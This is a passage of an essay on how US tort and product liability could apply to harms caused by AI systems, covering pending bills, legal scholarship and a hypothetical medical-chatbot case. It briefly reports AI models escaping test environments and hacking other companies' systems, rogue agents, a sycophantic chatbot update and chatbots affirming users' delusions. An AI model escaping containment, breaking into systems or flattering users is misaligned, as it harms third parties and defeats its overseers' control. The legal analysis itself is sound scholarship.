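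The law does not change either design test. The defence that the AI acted on its own was never much use in strict liability cases, because a product that injures someone by acting on its own may well be defective for that reason. It was more promising in negligence cases, where a developer could have argued that the model's behaviour was an independent event that broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the injury.

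AB 316 leaves part of that argument available, because defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A developer can no longer argue that its model became hostile by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that insecure code would make a model hostile. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. A small business that only used an AI tool also loses the defence, though it can still blame the tool's developer.

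AB 316 will probably make little difference to the Raines. OpenAI blames Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and his earlier illness, and the law allows both arguments.

### Liability without a defect

The AI LEAD Act suits people injured by a product better than companies whose computers an AI agent has broken into. Such a company may never have used the product, and its losses may be purely financial, which state product law generally does not cover. Hacking laws usually require intent, and the developer may not have intended the break-in. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing American law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who will pay.

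The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published the bill as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. On this description, the company could base its claim on the break-in itself and would not have to find a flaw in the training or propose a better reward signal.

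The argument for this approach is that the developer chose to build and release the agent, while the victim had no say. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs points to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The argument against it is that a developer could have to pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. That seems tolerable for an act that looks deliberate, such as hacking, because otherwise the victim bears the loss.

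Much would depend on the meaning of "unintended". If it covers anything that the developer's behaviour rules forbid, claimants could use the clause easily, because models break those rules fairly often. But a company that trained its agent to collect data aggressively might avoid the clause by admitting that it intended this. Its victims would then have to rely on the design tests or other laws. The clause also would not help users such as Leah and Adam Raine, who were not third parties. Even Suzanne Adams's estate might fail, because Soelberg, not ChatGPT, attacked her.

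Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three current bills on advanced AI, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it has only one Republican backer. Other proposals in Congress are narrower. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under civil and criminal law. Including operators makes sense when a customer gives an agent reckless instructions, but it could also punish a customer who could not have known what the agent might do.

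The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written two model bills for states. The first (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would classify the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The second would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm without proof of "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". The institute compares advanced AI to blasting and storing explosives, activities for which the law has long held people liable however careful they were. It also argues that victims cannot prove their case when the evidence is inside a laboratory. This is somewhat overstated, because American courts can order companies to hand over their records, but those records may not show why training produced a dangerous behavior.

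Developers object that such liability would inhibit innovation. The Institute for Law & AI, discussing an earlier California bill, replies that strict liability only makes them pay for the harm they cause. This reply is incomplete because a developer does not receive all the benefits of its model. If users benefit greatly but pay little, a company that must cover every loss could withdraw a model that does more good than harm.

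### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would give AI developers a safe harbour in return for publishing information about how they trained their models and what the models are meant to do (VentureBeat, 2025). In Illinois, SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol. The protocol must explain how the developer assesses these risks, what thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks and whether outsiders check its work (Illinois General Assembly).

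The best reason for a safe harbour is that current law can penalise companies for being candid, whether in a carmaker's cost comparisons or a developer's list of its model's failings. Protection from lawsuits would remove one reason to keep quiet. It would also make a developer's costs easier to predict, which might bring some insurers back.

A company can follow a good procedure and still release a dangerous product. The flattering GPT-4o update had passed the tests that could have blocked its launch, and the FAA's draft review found no breach of FAA rules in how Boeing had presented MCAS. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to ask what would make a system safe, rather than which requirements they must meet to keep a regulator from winning in court. The Illinois bill would also remove liability for carelessness in the worst disasters, where victims would need compensation most.

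The AI LEAD Act gives less weight to compliance with safety rules. A product that breaks a rule is automatically defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses, but a product that follows the rule can still be defective. A jury would still give careful developers some credit, and this approach seems better while safety rules for AI are so new.

### The American Law Institute's project

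Courts may get guidance sooner from the American Law Institute, whose 1998 Restatement supplied the AI LEAD Act's rule on alternative designs. Its council approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. The project will produce a set of principles rather than another Restatement because there were too few decided cases to restate, as its leader, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, explains in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale is also one of the project's reporters, the scholars who write the text. Only the institute's members and the project's participants can read the drafts.

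The project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage, so it would cover a suicide or a car crash, but perhaps not the claims of the ChatGPT users who say they suffered delusions without physical injury. Geistfeld expects difficulties with opaque systems, general-purpose models, open-source code and long supply chains. The AI LEAD Act is vague or harsh on the same points.

A judge can adopt principles without waiting for Congress and can reject any part that works badly. But principles are not binding, and several state supreme courts refused to follow the institute's last attempt to settle the test for design defects. Papers that the institute features alongside the project already disagree about the starting point. One proposes returning to the 1965 Restatement's consumer-expectations test for products that malfunction, while another defends negligence as the main basis for claims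 over how developers build and release large general-purpose models.

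## How legal scholars would apply the tests to trained systems

Two of the American Law Institute's reporters disagree about where to start. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, favours consumer expectations, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, favours negligence. Other scholars would examine the training choices, the developer's intentions or the system's overall safety record, and some would not look for a defect at all. The choice of approach can determine whether an injured person receives any compensation.

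### Training choices as the design

Ramakrishnan considers Catherine Sharkey probably the most prominent defender of using product liability for AI. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) argues that existing law can cope with systems that learn. Sharkey would let a claimant rely on many of a developer's choices, from the settings engineers fix before training to how they clean the data and test the model. A claimant could meet the usual demand for a reasonable alternative design by proposing a better option for one of these choices. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) similarly argues for moving liability from the people who supervise an AI system in use to the people who built it, because a supervisor cannot make up for a poor design.

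Abraham and Sharkey write in *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026) that the design-defect standard depends on outcomes, not on how the AI reached its decision. A court applying this standard therefore does not have to explain any single output.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* applies the approach to the lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in 2024. She later suspected that her lawyer had misled her and showed his letters to ChatGPT, whose response supported her suspicion. She fired him, tried to reopen the case and filed dozens of motions that courts found served no legitimate purpose. Nippon Life is seeking $10.3 million. *Designed to Cross* proposes three alternative designs: built-in refusals to give conclusions about a user's own case, a notice of what information the chatbot lacks about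 the relevant court, and outside vetting before release.

Naming the alternatives makes the claim much easier to judge, but the essay goes too far in saying they existed in 2012. Nobody then had to make a large language model recognise a conclusion about a user's own case, and a model strict enough to refuse every such conclusion would also refuse to tell a tenant whether an eviction notice is valid. Nippon Life's loss is also purely financial, which product liability does not usually cover.

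Ramakrishnan thinks the word "design" misdescribes training. Engineers automate a search for settings that work, so the numbers inside a model are "discovered rather than designed". Suppose a model has a sound system prompt but a dangerous tendency that better testing would have revealed. Jurors should ask how much testing the developer should have done, but California's standard instruction tells them to consider the cost and disadvantages of an alternative design. The instruction fits even worse when a developer's employees fail to notice that a customer is misusing the model, because there may be nothing wrong with the model. Sharkey answers that testing can be evidence in a product case too. Ramakrishnan accepts this but expects the focus on design to distort the weight jurors give that evidence.

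His objection is stronger for testing and monitoring than for training. OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up ratings when it trained GPT-4o, and a court can ask whether it should have, even though OpenAI did not choose the individual numbers inside the model. The practical drawback is that a claimant may have to pay to retrain a model several times to prove that another choice would have been safer.

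### Departures from the developer's intent

Claimants could avoid that cost if dangerous behaviour counted as a manufacturing defect, because they would only have to show that the system departed from its maker's intended design. Tesla defeated such a claim in *Benavides* because the plaintiffs had no specification to compare the car with. Chatbot developers publish documents that resemble specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both describe how a model should behave, so a lawyer could compare the relevant page with the transcript of a conversation.

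The latest versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are harder to use in this way, because jurors can tell whether a chatbot broke a specific prohibition much more easily than whether it showed too little care. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care. Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, relies mostly on explanations and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters.

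The 1998 Restatement defines a manufacturing defect by the maker's evident intent, and Geistfeld reads it as defining a malfunction the same way. This works for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. An airbag that responds correctly to those triggers has done what the maker intended, even if a passenger still gets hurt. But AI developers often state their safety aims as results, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful reply then departs from the developer's intent, even if nobody could have prevented it. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax". Developers could reduce it by setting fewer safety goals, which the law should not encourage.

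A more familiar reply is that every copy of a model behaves alike, so the flaw must be in the design. A claimant could answer that the units to compare are the chatbot's replies, not the copies of the model. Two people can ask the same question, and one may get a good reply and the other a dangerous one, much as one bottle in a batch may explode. But the exploding bottle has a flaw that the others lack, whereas both users had the same odds of a dangerous reply, and those odds came from the model. *Designed to Cross* also warns that liability for individual outputs would be "infinite in scope" and practically uninsurable. This exaggerates the liability, since only replies that injure somebody would lead to damages.

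The developer's intentions can also be a poor standard of safety. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* observes that a product can match its seller's specification and still fail if the specification is inadequate for the problem. A developer's published rules also may not reveal what it trained its model to do. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would use the goals that a system visibly pursues as a proxy for intent, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. Under their approach, a model's consistent pursuit of users' approval would be evidence against its developer, even if the developer's published rules prohibited flattery.

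Behaviour rules seem more useful as evidence than as the test itself. Ramakrishnan doubts that even a model's worst flaws are manufacturing defects. But he suggests that courts might let jurors infer carelessness when a model acts against its developer's specific intentions. The developer could still argue that it had been careful, so it would not automatically be liable for every lapse.

### Comparing the system with people and rivals

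A court could also ignore the training and the rules and judge how safely the system performs. According to Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024), Geistfeld suggested in 2017 that the maker of a self-driving car should not be liable if its cars are at least twice as safe as human drivers. If human drivers caused four injuries per million miles, the cars could cause no more than two. Choi also quotes Ryan Abbott, who would treat the AI like a person and "focus on the AI's act rather than its design". Abbott's standard is the "reasonable computer", modeled on the reasonable person in negligence law.

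A test based on total injuries would use evidence that courts already know. Ramakrishnan points out that judges in car cases already look at overall fatality rates, and that they don't need to understand a neural network any more than they need to understand a driver's brain. Such a test also rewards developers for preventing as many injuries as possible, including ordinary ones that would never make the news.

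But a car that halved total deaths might still hit more cyclists than human drivers do, and if courts looked only at totals, its maker would owe an injured cyclist nothing. Bryant Walker Smith, another scholar Choi cites, expected courts to ask instead whether a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better in the same circumstances. This test would protect the cyclist but be much harsher on the maker. Even a car ten times as safe as a human driver will sometimes crash where an ordinary driver would have braked, and the maker would get no credit for the crashes the car avoided.

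Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, would consider the type of mistakes a system makes as well as the number. She asks whether a person could understand the mistake, work around it and limit the damage. She also notes that the reasonable person is not the average person, who occasionally texts while driving, so a system that does better than the average person may still be too dangerous.

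Performance tests are harder to apply to chatbots than to cars because it is unclear whom to compare a chatbot with. A teenager who writes to one about suicide might otherwise have talked to a counsellor, a friend or nobody. Comparing a chatbot with other chatbots is easier, since testers can put the same questions to all of them. But if a court used the average rival as the standard, that standard would be low in a careless industry, and if it used the best one, every other developer would risk liability.

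### What users expect

Geistfeld now proposes returning to the consumer expectations test. He reads section 402A of the 1965 Restatement as a kind of warranty that tort law attaches to products. Unlike a contractual warranty, it does not require a direct sale, and the seller cannot simply disclaim it. A product breaches the warranty when it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. The defect is the failure of performance, so the victim doesn't have to identify a flaw in the design. A chatbot's filter would be defective if it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning of its inherent dangers. Consumers with such a warning would not expect a perfect filter, so the test would eliminate the perfection tax.

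That solves one problem but makes the warning very important. If a general notice that chatbots make mistakes were enough, the test would protect AI developers for the same reason it appealed to cigarette makers. Courts could prevent this by being strict about what counts as an adequate warning, since a general notice does not warn a diabetic that a chatbot's advice about insulin is unreliable.

The public also has few settled views about how a chatbot should behave, although expectations are clearer in some settings than in others. Rane describes a Canadian tribunal that held an airline to information its chatbot had invented, because customers could reasonably believe it. Most people would agree that an airline's customer service should describe its terms correctly, but they might agree much less about how a general chatbot should answer someone with a delusion.

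The injured person may not be a consumer, so Ramakrishnan would test a product against society's expectations rather than the consumer's. This would help people like Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. The change seems sensible, and it would also bring the American test closer to the European one.

### Whether the developer was careful

In a negligence case, a court examines the conduct of the people who made the system. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, criticises other approaches for letting engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. He would compare engineers with a reasonable AI developer, who knows the field's common techniques but does not have to use cutting-edge research. A court might expect the equivalent of a doctorate from someone who trains models and much less from someone who cleans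 data. Following industry standards would not be a complete defence.

Experts may disagree too much for this standard to work. In that case, Choi suggests, courts could treat AI developers like doctors, who meet their duty by following an established practice even if other doctors reject it. This would allow competing methods, but it would also let AI companies set their own standard while they race one another.

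In *AI Malpractice*, Choi argues that courts can be strict for now because society does not yet depend on AI as it depends on medicine. Courts could adopt negligence or malpractice rules once AI becomes part of ordinary life.

Ramakrishnan argues for negligence partly because it covers more situations than product liability, which applies only when somebody sells or distributes a product. Product liability does not apply when a thief steals a badly protected model, or when a developer uses an unreleased model for its own work. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. OpenAI had not sold or distributed the model, so a design-defect claim would probably fail at once, while a negligence claim could proceed. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, adds that developers who give their models away should still have to take care.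 He compares exempting them to an old and discredited immunity for charities.

Negligence rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a careless developer might owe nothing if its sales chatbot defrauded a customer. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to behaviour by an AI system that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. He would also create a malfunction rule within negligence. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, for example, jurors could find the developer careless without further evidence about how it had trained or tested the model. Unlike the older malfunction theory, this rule would cover a chatbot that wrote fluently but behaved terribly.

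A 2024 essay in Noema argues that ordinary negligence law is too lenient. If OpenAI does all the standard training and testing, it is unlikely to be liable when a criminal gets around the safeguards and uses its model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. This may be too pessimistic, since ignoring a known danger is often good evidence of carelessness.

Gabriel Weil raises a more serious difficulty, which Ramakrishnan describes and then answers. The victim must prove that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have led the developer to fix the model or withhold it. That may be very hard to prove when the model is opaque.

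Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell into the sea and his captain made no attempt to save him. The crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after anyone had last seen him, so a rescue attempt might well have been useless. The appeal court still awarded full damages. Another American court has held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, jurors may infer that the act caused it. These cases are a good answer to Weil where the evidence of carelessness is strong, but they are less help to someone injured by a developer that tested fairly well and missed something.

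### Paying without a defect

Weil concludes that developers should pay for the harm their general-purpose models cause, whether or not they were careless. Others had reached similar conclusions about cars. In 2014 David Vladeck argued for strict liability when a driverless car crashes and nobody can explain why. In 2019 Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin questioned whether the idea of a defect was worth keeping for fully automated vehicles, because they feared that trials would become costly arguments about obscure engineering failures.

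Vladeck also considered giving legal personhood to machines that set their own priorities, which could make the machines liable. Idaho and Utah have since ruled out personhood for AI by statute, as Mukherjee and Chang note. A less radical approach would treat the AI system like an employee. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* suggests that AI agents come to resemble services as they grow more autonomous, so a company that uses one might be liable for the agent's mistakes much as an employer is for an employee's. A court would then have to decide what counts as a careless mistake by a machine, which again requires choosing a standard.

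Liability for all harm is simple and cheap for victims, and it gives the developer a reason to look for improvements that no court would think to require. Choi points out that this works only if the developer can find affordable ways to avoid the harm. Otherwise the liability is just a penalty for releasing the system, though he accepts that people who think AI is not ready for release may want that. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying the rule for dynamite users and lion tamers to every AI harm. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, thinks the standard economic theory is biased towards making businesses pay for all the injuries they cause.

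Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability can give a developer too little reason to prevent disasters that would bankrupt it. Suppose a company has $1 billion, its model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a $15 million safeguard would halve that chance. Under strict liability the company can lose only what it has, so the safeguard reduces its expected payment from $20 million to $10 million, which saves less than the safeguard costs. Under negligence, buying the safeguard might free the company from liability and save it the full $20 million. The company would then have a good reason to buy the safeguard, which prevents an average of $1 billion of harm. The argument depends on courts recognising that the safeguard was enough, and it would be weaker if the law required developers to carry a lot of insurance.

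Strict liability could also encourage riskier releases. A developer that offers a model through its own service can keep records of what users do. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, the victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used, and the developer may avoid liability. Negligence law gives developers the same incentive to publish, but a jury can find them careless for doing so.

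Abraham now takes a more mixed view than he did in 2019. He and Sharkey argue that existing law can resolve many AI cases, and that negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation should apply depending on the setting and the type of harm. This is probably the most realistic position, but it will produce disputes over which rule applies, because the same general-purpose model may give medical advice, write software and spend a user's money.

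### A medical chatbot and a rare patient

Suppose a company offers a free chatbot that helps people decide whether to see a doctor. The chatbot gives dangerously bad advice in 20 out of every million conversations, while the average human adviser would do so in 50. The company's rules require the chatbot to direct people with emergencies to hospital.

Ruth has Addison's disease, a rare condition in which the body makes too little of certain essential hormones, and she takes steroid tablets to replace them. She tells the chatbot this and says she has been vomiting all day. This is an emergency for her because she cannot keep the tablets down. The chatbot recommends rest and sips of water, which would be reasonable advice for most people with a stomach bug, and she dies overnight.

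About 100 of every million conversations involve somebody in Ruth's position. The chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10 of them, and a human adviser would do so in 2. An extra check for long-term illnesses would have reduced the chatbot's 10 failures to 1 but sent 500 people to hospital needlessly. If a failure costs $1 million on average and a needless visit costs $1,000, the check prevents $9 million of harm for $500,000.

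| What the court judges | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Design and training choices, compared with an alternative | The company, if Ruth's family can afford to prove what the check would have done |
| Departure from the company's intent | The company, because its rules required the chatbot to send her to hospital |
| Overall safety record | Her family, because the chatbot makes fewer than half as many dangerous errors as people do |
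| Users' expectations | The company, unless it clearly warned people with conditions like hers |
| The company's care | The company if it never tested the chatbot on rare illnesses; otherwise probably her family |
| The harm alone | The company |

A court that asked Walker Smith's narrower question would reach a different result from one that relied on the overall record, because a human adviser would have helped 98 out of 100 people in Ruth's position. Denying her family compensation is hard to justify when an inexpensive check would probably have saved her. But if the company withdrew the chatbot and its users went back to human advisers, 30 more people in every million would get dangerous advice. The design approach avoids both outcomes because it compares the chatbot with a better version of itself, and this is a good reason to prefer that approach here.

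That approach would not help Ruth's family if nobody knew how to build the check. Negligence law probably would not help them either, unless the company should have warned her or kept the chatbot off the market. The company would still have to pay if the court considered only the company's intentions or only the harm, and perhaps if it had given no clear warning.

A rule that made the company pay for all harm could also threaten a useful service. Even with the check, the chatbot would give dangerous advice 11 times in every million conversations, which would cost the company $11 million, or $11 per conversation. A hospital might pay that for a service that prevented many more injuries than it caused. A company probably could not afford to keep offering a free chatbot at that cost, even though the chatbot would be much safer than the human advisers its users would turn to instead.
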